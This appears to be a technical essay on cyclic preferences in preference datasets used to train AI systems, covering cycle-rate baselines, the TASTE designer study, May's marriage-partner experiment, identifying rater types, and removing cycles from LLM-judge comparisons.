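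Ten responses contain 120 triples, and three raters with random rankings produce a cycle in 6.7 of them on average. Yet one response still beats all the others about 68 percent of the time. With 100 responses, this falls to about 26 percent. Counting the prompts that have a cycle anywhere exaggerates how often the best response is in doubt, so it is better to count those with a cycle in the top tier.

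### When consistent raters cannot produce a cycle

Some kinds of disagreement never lead to a cycle. Suppose raters compare a short, a medium and a long response, and care only about length. Some prefer the short response, some the medium and some the long, but nobody ranks the medium one last. These preferences are single-peaked, which means the options can be placed along a line so that each rater has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction.

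The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority preferences are then transitive, at least with an odd number of raters. In the example, a cycle in one direction needs a majority to prefer short to medium and a majority to prefer long to short. Since none of the raters who prefer short to medium puts medium last, they all rank short first and long last. A majority therefore prefers short to long, which rules out the cycle. A cycle in the other direction fails in the same way, starting from the majority that prefers long to medium. With more options on the line, the median rater's favourite beats every other option.

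If raters disagree along a single dimension, pooling their rankings doesn't produce a cycle, however strongly they disagree. Cycles become possible when raters care about several qualities. If some raters put accuracy first, others brevity and others tone, each of three responses may be some rater's last choice, and the rankings can form Condorcet's pattern.

### Elections and opinion surveys

Real voters produce few cycles, at least in large groups. Adrian Van Deemen's 2014 review, *On the Empirical Relevance of Condorcet's Paradox*, found cycles in 25 of 265 elections from 37 studies, or 9.4 percent. That rate is probably too high, because researchers are more likely to write about an election that has a cycle. Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann avoided this problem in a 2012 study by extracting every suitable set of three candidates from a collection of ranked ballots. They found cycles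 in 0.7 percent of 883 such contests, and in 0.4 percent of contests built from American opinion surveys.

These contests had hundreds or thousands of voters, and random rankings would have produced cycles about 8.8 percent of the time. The low rates are consistent with a large electorate whose voters share some leanings or divide mainly along one political dimension. Preference datasets for AI systems usually have only a few raters per prompt, so these rates don't apply to them.

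### Ten designers and four image generators

Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, report cycle rates for a dataset closer to the ones developers use. Ten professional graphic designers, in two cohorts of five, compared images from four generators (FLUX.2 max, GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite) without knowing which generator had made each image. The prompts asked for designs such as posters, logos and social media posts.

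One cohort judged aesthetics on five criteria, and the other used four criteria to judge how well the images followed a description. Each criterion had its own 80 prompts. For each prompt, a designer saw the four images two at a time and clicked the better one, and could not declare a tie. A Bradley–Terry fit then turned each designer's answers into a ranking of the four images.

The researchers took the majority preference of the five designers on each pair of images and checked whether these preferences formed a cycle among the four images. In a simulation where the designers ranked the images at random, 21.1 percent of prompts had a cycle. The table compares the actual rates with this figure. It also gives the average Kendall's τ between designers, which is the share of pairs that two designers order the same way minus the share they order in opposite ways.

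| Cohort and criterion | Prompts with a cycle (of 80) | Rate | p-value against 21.1% | Average τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics: overall preference | 12 | 15.0% | not significant | 0.159 |
| Aesthetics: mood and tone | 10 | 12.5% | not significant | 0.147 |
| Aesthetics: visual hierarchy | 7 | 8.8% | 0.006 | 0.128 |
| Aesthetics: colour harmony | 11 | 13.8% | not significant | 0.103 |
| Aesthetics: typography | 6 | 7.5% | 0.001 | 0.119 |
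| Descriptions: overall preference | 12 | 15.0% | not significant | 0.163 |
| Descriptions: colour accuracy | 9 | 11.3% | 0.028 | 0.144 |
| Descriptions: spatial accuracy | 12 | 15.0% | not significant | 0.182 |
| Descriptions: typography | 5 | 6.3% | 0.0005 | 0.224 |

All nine rates are below the random rate of 21.1 percent, and four are significantly below it at the 5 percent level. Only the two typography results would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for nine tests. But the nine criteria together had cycles in 84 of 720 prompts, or 11.7 percent, well below the random rate. Each criterion had only 80 prompts, so most of the differences between criteria are too small to interpret.

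The 21.1 percent includes prompts where a cycle still leaves a Condorcet winner. Four images contain four triples, and each has a 6.9 percent chance of a cycle with five random raters, which makes 0.278 cyclic triples per prompt on average. A prompt with a cycle has two cyclic triples if all four images are in the top tier, and one otherwise. The average exceeds 0.211 by 0.067, so about 6.7 percent of prompts have two. The other 14.4 percent have one, and they divide equally between a cycle below a winner and a cycle above a loser, because reversing every ranking turns one into the other. About a third of the prompts with cycles would therefore still have a Condorcet winner.

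For comparison, Zhu and colleagues drew many sets of four items and five raters from three existing datasets. Pooling produced a cycle in 10.7 percent of cases for people ranking sushi, 14.6 percent for MovieLens film ratings, and 6.0 percent for the four best image generators in the test split of HPSv2, a dataset of human preferences between generated images. The film raters agreed more than the sushi raters did, with an average τ of 0.216 against 0.144, but produced more cycles. Part of the reason may be that films often tie on MovieLens's five-point scale, and any rule for breaking the ties adds some arbitrary orderings.

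### The missing individual cycles

Zhu and colleagues observed no circular triads in any designer's released answers. Taken at face value, this would make the designers remarkably consistent. Nine criteria, 80 prompts and five designers give 3,600 sets of answers with four triads each, or 14,400 triads. If each designer had a ranking but mistakenly answered against it on 1 percent of pairs, about 1 percent of the triads would be circular, so we would expect more than 140. To have a reasonable chance of producing none, the designers would have to make such a mistake less than once in several thousand comparisons.

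The collection procedure is a more likely explanation. The paper says the designers kept choosing between pairs "until their ranking was settled." If the interface filled in answers implied by earlier ones, or kept asking until the answers fitted a ranking, it would have removed circular triads before anyone could count them. The released pairs might also have been reconstructed from the final rankings. The paper does mention six comparisons per prompt, which is every possible pair, but it would be surprising if people choosing between images they often disagreed about gave a complete set of unedited answers with no slips.

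The derived rankings can't show whether individual designers have cyclic preferences either, since a ranking never contains a cycle. If a designer's six answers had included a circular triad, at least two of the images would have had the same number of wins and therefore equal Bradley–Terry scores, and some further rule would have had to rank one above the other. The analysis of pooled cycles uses these derived rankings, so its rates describe designers who have been made consistent, whether or not they originally were. *TASTE* therefore supports a claim about pooled rankings but offers little evidence that individual designers don't have cyclic preferences.

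### Low cycle rates and factions

Zhu and colleagues conclude from the low cycle rates that the designers share a weak common ranking, with individual noise on top, and are not divided into factions. They reason that factions would push the cycle rate above the random rate. They therefore recommend training one model on everybody's answers, and argue that a mixture of models would have no factions to recover.

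But factions don't have to produce cycles. If 60 percent of raters rank A>B>C and 40 percent rank C>B>A, the two factions disagree about every pair, and the majority preferences match the larger faction's ranking. The same is true of any two factions of unequal size. In a panel of five designers, any three with the same ranking decide every majority, whatever the other two think. Two factions would therefore lower the cycle rate, just as a common ranking would.

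Complete opposition between the camps would at least show up in Kendall's τ. With three designers on one side and two on the other, the average τ would be −0.2, whereas all nine averages in *TASTE* are positive. But a partial split could easily go unnoticed. Suppose three designers rank the images A>B>C>D and the other two rank them C>D>A>B. The camps agree on the order of A and B, and of C and D, but disagree about the other four pairs. The average τ is +0.2, which is within the range Zhu and colleagues report, and pooling the rankings produces no cycle.

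Even three camps in Condorcet's pattern are hard to detect with a small panel. If five raters are drawn at random from the three equal camps of Pool 1, they produce a cycle only when the camps have two, two and one members on the panel. That happens 90 times in 243, or 37 percent of the time. Otherwise one camp has a majority of at least three, and its ranking becomes the panel's. If half of the prompts divided raters like this and the other half had complete agreement, the overall rate would be 18.5 percent, still below 21.1 percent.

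Zhu and colleagues also have better evidence about factions, because they calculated how often each pair of designers agreed across all the prompts for a criterion. In each cohort, one designer stood out as agreeing least with the others. That designer was in the pair that disagreed most for all five aesthetic criteria in one cohort and for three of the four description criteria in the other. Stable factions would more naturally appear as two groups with high agreement within each, so this pattern makes them less likely. It doesn't rule out factions that change from one prompt to the next.

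### Choosing the right baseline

The random rate of 8.8 percent for three options applies only if the same raters judge all three pairs. It is that low because a consistent rater's answers are negatively correlated. If different people judge each pair and every answer is a coin flip, the three majorities are independent coin flips, and a cycle occurs 25 percent of the time. The rate is the same if each person has a consistent but random ranking and judges only one pair. With four options, 40 of the 64 possible sets of majorities contain a cycle, so using different people for each pair raises the baseline from about 21 percent to 62.5 percent.

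| Options and raters | How the answers arise | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 options, 3 raters | Random rankings, same raters for every pair | 5.6% |
| 3 options, 5 raters | Random rankings, same raters for every pair | 6.9% |
| 3 options, many raters | Random rankings, same raters for every pair | 8.8% |
| 3 options, many raters | Every division of raters among the six rankings equally likely | 6.25% |
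| 3 options, odd number per pair | Coin flips, different raters for each pair | 25% |
| 4 options, 5 raters | Random rankings, same raters for every pair | 21.1% |
| 4 options, odd number per pair | Coin flips, different raters for each pair | 62.5% |

The 6.25 percent figure comes from *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012), which uses another common definition of randomness. Under impartial culture, each rater's ranking is random, so a large group divides almost evenly among the six rankings. The 2012 paper instead treats all divisions of the group as equally likely, including lopsided ones where one ranking dominates and cycles rarely occur. Neither definition describes how real raters come to disagree.

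Choosing the wrong baseline can reverse the conclusion. Suppose different raters judged each pair in a dataset, and a developer finds cycles in 15 percent of triples. That rate looks like a sign of factions when compared with 8.8 percent, but suggests that the raters partly agree when compared with 25 percent.

A dataset with one answer per pair can contain cycles even when the population's majority preferences are transitive. For example, 60 percent of a population might prefer A to B, 60 percent B to C and 70 percent A to C. If three different people each judge one of the pairs, their answers form a cycle with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.22. These cycles would disappear if enough people judged each pair.

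A developer can simulate the dataset instead of relying on a standard figure. The simulation keeps the real record of which rater judged which pair, gives each rater a random ranking for each prompt, and counts the resulting cycles. Repeating it with coin flips instead of rankings gives the rate for raters with no preferences. The two rates will be the same if each rater judged only one pair per prompt.

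## Telling the two causes apart

A baseline shows whether a dataset has more cycles than chance would produce, but not whether the raters whose answers produced a particular cycle are consistent. If the dataset records who gave which answer, two measurements separate the three pools. One is the circular-triad rate, the share of raters whose answers to the three pairs form a cycle. The other is repeat agreement, the chance that a rater gives the same answer when shown the same pair again.

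| Raters | Circular-triad rate | Repeat agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Pool 1 (three consistent camps) | 0 | 1 |
| Pool 2 (each answer follows the cycle with probability 2/3) | 1/3 | 5/9 |
| Pool 3 (fixed cycles, two thirds forwards) | 1 | 1 |
| Two thirds from Pool 1, one third from Pool 3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Raters who adopt one of Pool 1's rankings at random each session | 0 | 5/9 |

All five populations produce the same pooled matrix, with two thirds at each step of the cycle. A Pool 2 rater follows the cycle both times with probability 4/9 and goes against it both times with probability 1/9, so the two answers match with probability 5/9. A developer needs both measurements, as the last two rows show. The mixture of Pools 1 and 3 has the same circular-triad rate as Pool 2, and only the repeats show that its raters have settled preferences. Raters who change their ranking between sessions look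 like Pool 1 until someone repeats a question on another day. Real figures will be less tidy because consistent raters also slip, which the slip test allows for.

A developer who has no repeated comparisons might drop every rater who gave a circular triad and check whether the pooled cycle survives. In Pool 2 it would survive, even though none of the raters has a ranking. A third of them drop out, and the rest, whose answers fit a ranking by chance, still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by five to four each, so they look like Condorcet's camps.

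Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show how to split disagreement into a lasting part, which comes from stable differences between people, and a chance part by repeating questions. For a given pair, the lasting part is the probability that two different raters disagree minus the probability that one rater disagrees with their own earlier answer. In all three pools, two different raters disagree on a pair 4/9 of the time. Pool 2 raters disagree with themselves just as often, so none of their disagreement is lasting. In Pools 1 and 3 nobody changes an answer, so all of the disagreement is lasting. The method can't separate Pool 1 from Pool 3 because it treats each question on its own, and a cycle involves three questions.

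Repeats on a single pair also can't distinguish raters who answer at random because they are careless from raters who do so because they have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues show that a "no preference" option resolves this. In their simulations, a developer had to decide whether to treat disagreement as noise, personalise the model or ask for more information. Only the combination of repeats and a "no preference" option reliably led to the right choice, with 512 single answers per question and at most 64 repeats. The simulated raters matched the theory's assumptions, so real raters will probably require more data.

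### Adding up the shares around a cycle

Without rater identities, a developer has only the pooled matrix, but it can sometimes prove that some raters are cyclic. Write P(A>B) for the share of answers that prefer A to B, and add up the shares around the cycle:

S = P(A>B) + P(B>C) + P(C>A)

S is also the average number of these steps that a rater agrees with. A rater who agrees with all three has a cycle, and a rater who agrees with none has the reverse cycle. Consistent raters therefore agree with one or two, so S lies between 1 and 2 if everyone is consistent.

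Now suppose a fraction f of the raters agree with all three steps. The others agree with at most two, so

S ≤ 3f + 2(1 − f) = 2 + f

and f must be at least S − 2. By the same reasoning, if S is below 1, at least a fraction 1 − S of the raters hold the reverse cycle.

If 70 percent of answers favour each step, S = 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 2.1, so at least 10 percent of the raters must be cyclic. The share could be 10 percent, with Condorcet's three camps making up 30 percent each. Each step then gets the votes of the cyclic raters and two of the camps, or 10 + 30 + 30 = 70 percent. It could also be 100 percent, with 70 percent of raters following the cycle and 30 percent following its reverse.

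Slips don't push S above 2 if they are equally likely on every pair. A rater who ranks A>B>C and slips with probability e agrees with A over B and with B over C with probability 1 − e each, and with C over A with probability e. The expected total is 2 − e. A rater with one of the opposite rankings, such as C>B>A, has an expected total of 1 + e, which is also at most 2. If error rates differ between pairs, the first total becomes 2 − a − b + c, where a and b are the error rates on the neighbouring pairs and c is the rate on the best and worst options. This exceeds 2 only if c is greater than a + b. That would be odd, but it could happen if, for example, the interface displayed one of the responses badly when comparing the best and worst options.

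An S from 1 to 2 doesn't prove that the raters are consistent. In Pool 3, S is exactly 2 and every rater is cyclic. The proportion of cyclic raters can be at most 1 minus the gap between the largest and smallest majority shares. In the earlier example, camps of 40, 30 and 30 percent produced majorities of 70, 70 and 60 percent. S is 2 and the gap is 10 percentage points, so anywhere from none to 90 percent of the raters could be cyclic.

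S can also reveal cyclic answers that a developer would miss by checking only for cycles in the pooled matrix. If a group chooses A over B and B over C 90 percent of the time and A over C 70 percent, as the adviser did, the majorities fit the ranking A>B>C. But S = 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, so at least a tenth of the raters would give cyclic answers if they judged all three pairs.

The argument requires the same population to judge all three pairs. Suppose one group ranks A>B>C and judges A–B and B–C, while another group ranks C>A>B and judges only C–A. Then S is 3, although everyone is consistent. This problem can easily arise when a developer merges comparisons from different vendors or countries. Assigning pairs to raters at random avoids it.

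### More options and sampling error

The condition that S is at most 2 is equivalent to P(C>A) ≤ P(C>B) + P(B>A). This is called the triangle inequality because, similarly, the direct distance from C to A is never longer than the distance through B. With more options, a developer checks every triple in both directions, which makes 20 checks for five options. If there are at most five options and every check passes, some population of consistent raters could have produced the matrix.

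With six or more options, a matrix can pass every triangle check and still be impossible for consistent raters to produce. Suppose there are three essays, each with an original and a revised version. Every rater prefers each revision to the originals of the other two essays, but each original beats its own revision half the time. All other pairs are evenly split. This matrix passes every triangle check, but a consistent rater can prefer the original to its revision for only one essay. A rater who did so for essays 1 and 2 would prefer revision 2 to original 1, original 1 to revision 1, revision 1 to original 2, and original 2 to revision 2, which is a cycle. With consistent raters, the shares who prefer each original to its revision can therefore add up to at most 1, but here they add up to 1.5. A complete list of such conditions becomes unmanageable as options are added, so in practice a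 developer would use a linear-programming solver to check whether any mixture of rankings fits the matrix.

If some pairs are missing, the developer can apply the original argument to longer cycles. A consistent rater agrees with at most three steps of a cycle of four, so the four shares add up to at most 3 if every rater is consistent. Any excess over 3 is again a minimum for the fraction of cyclic raters.

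Sampling error is a bigger obstacle than the number of options. If n different raters judge each pair, the standard error of S is the square root of the sum of p(1 − p)/n over the three shares p. With shares of 0.7 and 100 answers per pair, the standard error is about 0.08, so an S of 2.1 is just over one standard error above the limit. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true value of 2.1 at the 5 percent level, a developer needs about 400 answers per pair, and few preference datasets have more than a handful.

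Choosing which cycles to test after looking at the data makes the problem worse. With one answer per pair, every pooled cycle has an S of 3, even if the raters are consistent and the cycle is a coincidence. The developer can avoid this by using half of the answers to find the cycles and their direction, and the other half to calculate S. Averaging S over many prompts then compensates for having few answers on each. But if the first half is too small to find real cycles, the average will move towards 1.5 and the test will detect nothing.

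### Choosing a marriage partner

A 1954 experiment by the mathematician Kenneth May, reported in *Intransitivity, Utility, and the Aggregation of Preference Patterns*, produced both a pooled cycle and individual cycles. May asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. Partner x was very intelligent, plain and well off. Partner y was intelligent, very good looking and poor. Partner z was fairly intelligent, good looking and rich. Partner x beats y on intelligence and wealth, y beats z on intelligence and looks, and z beats x on looks and wealth, so anyone who picks the partner who is better on more qualities will have cyclic preferences.

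| Answers to the three pairs | Students |
|---|---|
| x>y>z | 21 |
| Cycle: x over y, y over z, z over x | 17 |
| y>z>x | 12 |
| y>x>z | 7 |
| z>y>x | 4 |
| x>z>y | 1 |
| z>x>y | 0 |
| Reverse cycle | 0 |

The pooled answers form the same cycle as the 17 students' answers. Because May recorded each student's pattern, we can remove those 17 and count the majorities again.

| Pair | All 62 students | The 45 with consistent answers |
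|---|---|---|
| x against y | 39–23 | 22–23 |
| y against z | 57–5 | 40–5 |
| z against x | 33–29 | 16–29 |

Among the consistent students, the cycle disappears. Partner y beats both of the others, and x beats z. May's group cycle needed the cyclic students' votes, so it is not a Condorcet cycle by the definition used here. Condorcet's pattern also requires a camp with the ranking z>x>y, and no student gave that ranking. Partner y leads x by only one vote, but the reversal between z and x is clear and would break the original cycle whichever way the vote between x and y went.

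The pooled totals alone would have given very little information about how many students were cyclic. S is (39 + 57 + 33)/62, or about 2.08, so at least five students must have been cyclic. The gap between the largest and smallest shares limits the number to at most 38, and the true number was 17. Even the minimum of five applies only to these students, and the standard error of S, about 0.09, is too large to justify a claim about students in general.

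May explained the 17 cycles by the rule of choosing whoever was better on two qualities out of three. Indecision could have produced much the same numbers, even though all 17 cycles run in the direction the rule predicts. Of the 57 students who chose y over z, 38 chose x over y and 29 chose z over x. If those two choices were unrelated, about 19 students would have made both and completed the cycle, slightly more than the 17 who did. Students who firmly preferred y to z and wavered about x would fit the counts as well as students who followed a rule. Repeating the questions could help distinguish the two explanations, which one set of answers per student can't do, because students following a rule would give the same cycle again.

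### Finding out what types of rater there are

Knowing that raters are consistent doesn't tell a developer which rankings they hold or how many people hold each. A developer who wants to serve separate camps needs to know both. In general, one comparison per rater isn't enough to learn this, however many raters take part.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove this with a population made up of two equal groups with opposite preferences. Each rater's score for a response is a weighted sum of its features, and the two groups have the same weights with opposite signs. Their answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, so if one group prefers one response to another with probability p, the other group does so with probability 1 − p. The pooled share is one half for every pair, whatever the weights are, so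 a population with strong opposing views is indistinguishable from one with weak opposing views or none.

Asking each rater to pick the best of three responses can solve the problem. Suppose the responses are short, medium and long, and each step in length raises the score by 2 for half of the raters and lowers it by 2 for the rest. Under the standard extension of the Bradley–Terry model to three options, 44 percent of raters pick the short response, 12 percent the medium one and 44 percent the long one. Indifferent raters would pick each a third of the time. The general result assumes that scores are linear in known features, that choices follow this logistic model, and that the sets of responses vary enough. It relies on an earlier economics theorem by Fox and colleagues. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) similarly reports that best-of-three choices, unlike pairwise ones, can identify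 correlations between rewards, meaning whether raters who value one response highly also tend to value another.

Two comparisons from the same rater also distinguish a population divided between opposing preferences from an indifferent one. In the example, a rater who prefers longer responses will usually choose medium over short and long over medium. In the divided population, 39.5 percent of raters choose the longer response both times, compared with 25 percent in the indifferent population.

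*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves that two comparisons per rater can in principle reveal the entire distribution of types. It represents each rater as a direction in the space of response features. A comparison shows which side of a plane the rater's direction is on, so the answers give the share of raters on each side. One comparison per rater is not enough, because two equal camps with opposite directions put half the raters on each side of any plane, whatever those directions are. Two comparisons per rater also show how many of the raters on one side of a plane are on a given side of another, and with enough different planes this determines the distribution. One graded answer per rater, such as one that includes whether the preference is strong, also works for almost any threshold of "strong".

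These results depend on strong assumptions. Utilities must be linear in the features, all raters must have weights of the same overall size, and the developer must be able to find a pair of responses for every direction. The main proofs also assume that raters never make mistakes, although Ge and colleagues extend the results for several comparisons to random answers. Finding the full distribution also takes more raters than finding its average and spread.

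The claim that two comparisons suffice is consistent with the proof by Chidambaram and colleagues, which covers only one comparison per rater. They write more broadly that pairwise comparisons fail for any finite amount of data per rater, but the calculation above shows that their counterexample fails when there are two linked answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* also makes the broader claim, without specifying how many comparisons each rater makes. One pairwise answer per rater is too little, but either a second answer or a third option can supply the missing information.

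Two results about the average rater are harder to reconcile. Ge and colleagues prove that one comparison per rater is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that anonymous comparisons aren't enough to rank responses by average reward. The results differ because they make different assumptions about how strongly each rater may feel. Suppose 70 percent of raters score A higher than B by 1 point and 30 percent score B higher than A by 3 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, about 53 percent of answers favour A. A population in which everyone scores A higher by 0.1 points would give the same share. But B has the higher average score in the divided population, while A has the higher average score in the uniform one.

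Shirali and colleagues allow such differences in strength. Ge and colleagues give every rater's weights the same overall size, which rules out raters who feel more strongly than others about everything. They can also ask questions in every direction to work out how strongly each rater feels about a particular pair. If we doubt that all raters care equally, their more optimistic result therefore doesn't justify claiming that a dataset reveals average welfare. With two linked answers from each person, Shirali and colleagues can estimate how much the score difference between two responses varies across raters, but their formula is an approximation that works best when the variation is small. Halpern and colleagues mention response times as another clue to how strongly a rater feels.

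All of these methods assume that each rater has a score for every response, so none of them allows for a cyclic rater. Best-of-three choices and rankings also hide any cycle. If a Pool 3 rater has to pick one response out of three, the choice will look like a consistent rater's favourite.

Two linked comparisons don't have this drawback. In fact, they are enough to measure the circular-triad rate even if nobody judges all three pairs. Mark each answer as agreeing or disagreeing with a step of the cycle. A rater's three answers form a circular triad when all three marks are the same. Otherwise two marks match and the third differs, so two of the three possible pairings of marks are mismatched. If d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the shares of raters with a mismatch in each pairing, then

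circular-triad rate = 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃)/2

Each share is 2/3 in Pool 1, 4/9 in Pool 2 and 0 in Pool 3, which gives rates of 0, 1/3 and 1. A developer can randomly assign each rater two of the three pairs and estimate each share from a separate group. With 100 raters in each group and Pool 2's shares, the standard error of the rate is about 4 percentage points. This method doesn't identify which raters are cyclic or distinguish slips from stable cycles, so the developer still needs repeats.

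### What public datasets record

Preference datasets typically don't include rater identifiers, as Ge and colleagues point out. Some newer ones do, but their questions can't produce a circular triad.

| Dataset | Rater identity | What a rater does | Can it show circular triads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic, 2022) | Not released | Chooses between two responses | No |
| PRISM (2024) | Kept | Scores up to four responses on a 100-point scale | No, scores always give a ranking |
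| Community Alignment (Meta, 2025) | Kept | Picks the best of four responses | No, one choice can't form a cycle |
| MultiPref (Allen Institute for AI, 2024) | Kept | Compares two responses, with ties allowed | Only if one rater happened to judge three linked pairs |

HH-RLHF records the text of the chosen and rejected responses but not who chose. It also lacks the three linked pairs needed to calculate S. PRISM and Community Alignment are better suited to finding types of rater, since both link many judgments to the same person and offer more than two responses at a time. Neither can show whether that person's choices between pairs would form a cycle.

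MultiPref comes closest, because four people judged each pair and the data identify them. A developer could search it for prompts where the same person judged two linked pairs, and use the formula above if there are enough such prompts. But MultiPref wasn't designed to give each rater a complete set of three pairs, so any complete sets arose by chance and may not be representative.

A small additional collection would supply the missing data. For one prompt with three responses, 50 raters could each judge all three pairs, then repeat one pair, chosen at random, in a later session. The 200 answers would cost $100 at the 50 cents per answer used in Ghafouri and colleagues' cost example. If a quarter of the raters gave circular triads, the standard error of that share would be about 6 percentage points. Repeating the collection on a sample of prompts would show whether the pattern is general.

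## Cycles in the judgments of a language model used as a rater

Developers often replace human raters with a language model, usually called a judge, because it costs less and can repeat a comparison hundreds of times. A language model's output is partly random, so a judge can answer the same question differently each time, and its repeated answers form a matrix of shares, as a crowd's do. The judge may have one ranking and make occasional errors, follow a cycle, or switch between several consistent rankings. In the last case, pooling its answers can produce a cycle even though there is only one rater.

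Developers usually put each comparison to a model judge in a fresh conversation, so its answers are not linked in the way that one person's answers are. If a judge picked one of Pool 1's three rankings at random for each comparison, developers could not distinguish it from a Pool 2 rater, however many questions they asked.

### How common the cycles are

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo gave non-transitive judgments of other models' outputs, and generally gave more of them when the models were close in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, was less consistent regardless of the difference in quality. Slips could explain why closeness matters, because near-equal responses are easy to confuse. Conflicting criteria could also explain it, because two responses of similar overall quality often have different strengths.

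How common cycles appear to be depends on how researchers count them. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) tested four judges on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and found average transitivity violation rates of only 0.8 to 4.1 percent, but 33 to 67 percent of the documents had at least one violation.

### Removing cycles as errors

Most work on model judges treats cycles as faults. *ELSPR* (2025) proposes a way to remove non-transitive preferences from the data used to train judges. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, remove cycles while a language model is learning from a judge's comparisons of its responses. On prompts from the benchmark RewardBench 2, with four responses each, they found at least one cycle in GPT-5.2's comparisons for 5.0 percent of prompts and in DeepSeek-V3.2's for 8.2 percent. A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would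 produce at least one cycle for 62.5 percent of prompts on average.

The method assumes that the responses have a true ranking and that each of the judge's answers agrees with it independently, with the same probability p, which is above one half. Wrong answers about responses far apart in the ranking then create the most cycles. If the judge prefers the worst of five responses to the best, each of the three in between completes a cycle when the judge compares it correctly with both, which has probability p². A correct answer is part of a cycle only if another answer in the cycle is wrong. For errors that span most of the ranking, Liu, Zhang and colleagues estimate that a wrong answer is part of at least p/(1−p) times as many cycles as a correct one. This ratio is four when p is 0.8.

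The method has four steps:

1. The judge compares every pair of responses to a prompt. Each answer becomes an arrow from winner to loser, and a tie produces no arrow.
2. A fast heuristic puts the responses in order. It moves any response with no losses to the front and any with no wins to the back. If there are none, it takes the response with the most wins minus losses, and then repeats the process on the rest.
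3. The method deletes every arrow that contradicts this order. The remaining arrows approximate the maximum acyclic subgraph, which is the largest set of answers that fits one ranking.
4. Each response's reward is its wins minus its losses among the remaining arrows.

If the only three responses form a cycle, each has one win and one loss, so an arbitrary tie-break decides which comes first. If A comes first, the method deletes the preference for C over A and gives A, B and C rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Using the win rate as the reward would have scored them equally.

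Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained two models on 1,000 user prompts, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. They tested both models on Arena-Hard (difficult user requests), MT-Bench (two-turn conversations) and WritingBench. The table gives means and standard deviations over five runs.

| Model and benchmark | Win rate as reward | Cycles removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, Arena-Hard | 51.6 ± 1.0 | 52.9 ± 1.1 |
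| Qwen3-14B, MT-Bench first turn | 7.58 ± 0.11 | 8.06 ± 0.10 |
| Qwen3-14B, MT-Bench second turn | 7.10 ± 0.19 | 7.54 ± 0.34 |
| Qwen3-14B, WritingBench | 8.44 ± 0.04 | 8.56 ± 0.05 |
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard | 51.9 ± 0.8 | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, MT-Bench first turn | 6.89 ± 0.16 | 7.46 ± 0.08 |
| Qwen3-8B, MT-Bench second turn | 6.66 ± 0.19 | 6.79 ± 0.08 |
| Qwen3-8B, WritingBench | 8.39 ± 0.04 | 8.37 ± 0.04 |

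The gains on the first turn of MT-Bench are clear, but those on Arena-Hard could be chance. Cycle removal beat the win rate by 1.3 points on Arena-Hard, but a method nearly equivalent to the win rate also beat it, by 0.9 points (52.5 to 51.6). That method, HodgeRank, fits scores to the answers by least squares. When the judge has compared every pair, HodgeRank's scores are proportional to wins minus losses. Once the training algorithm standardises the rewards, HodgeRank and the win rate differ only in how they treat ties.

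The cycle rate also suggests that few of the judge's errors are random. With four responses, a single wrong answer creates a cycle if it falls on any of three of the six pairs, so the cycle rate should be about three times the error rate. Qwen3-32B's cycle rate of 6.7 percent implies random errors in a little over 2 percent of answers, or slightly more allowing for ties. But the same judge, with the same prompt, was wrong on 14 percent of the comparisons that had a known answer. Under the paper's assumptions, most of the judge's errors must be systematic, and deleting cycles won't correct errors that are consistent with a ranking.

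Some of the cycles may not be errors. The judge's main prompt lists five criteria with weights of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent. Suppose the first criterion ranks the responses A>B>C, the second B>C>A, and the other three C>A>B. A judge that added up the weights of the criteria each response wins would produce the same cycle every time, preferring A to B by 75 to 25, B to C by 55 to 45, and C to A by 70 to 30. Liu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that preferences over several attributes can be genuinely cyclic, and that their method may then remove valid answers.

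A judge with a low cycle rate isn't necessarily accurate. A prompt that told the judge to declare a tie whenever in doubt cut the cycle rate from 6.7 to 2.3 percent, but accuracy fell from 85.7 to 76.8 percent. The judge produced fewer cycles partly because it picked a winner less often.

### A judge with several rankings

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) argues that a model's cycles come from several rankings, each consistent on its own. Models learn from text by millions of authors and then from the feedback of many raters, so one model might contain many perspectives, which the paper calls a "parliament of thoughts".

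Seven open-weight models compared pairs of items in four tasks, with 50 items per task. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should sacrifice (from the Moral Machine experiment), the larger of two American cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each model judged all 1,225 pairs in each task several times, with four wordings of the prompt, both orders of presentation, and random letters as labels.

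Chawla and colleagues first tested whether one ranking with noise could explain the answers. If the noise is independent for each item, the choices should obey strong stochastic transitivity, which means that when a model prefers A to B and B to C at least half the time, it prefers A to C at least as often as the more frequent of those two preferences. They averaged the shortfall from this standard over all triples and compared it with the shortfall in 1,000 simulated datasets, where each choice depended only on the difference between two items' Borda scores. An item's Borda score is its average chance of being preferred to the other items.

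The real shortfall was significantly larger in nearly all cases. This held when the researchers repeated the test separately for each combination of wording and order, so mixing prompts or showing one option first can't explain it. But the size of the effect varied greatly, with a median excess of 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine and only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. With so many repeated answers, even a negligible departure from a single ranking is statistically significant.

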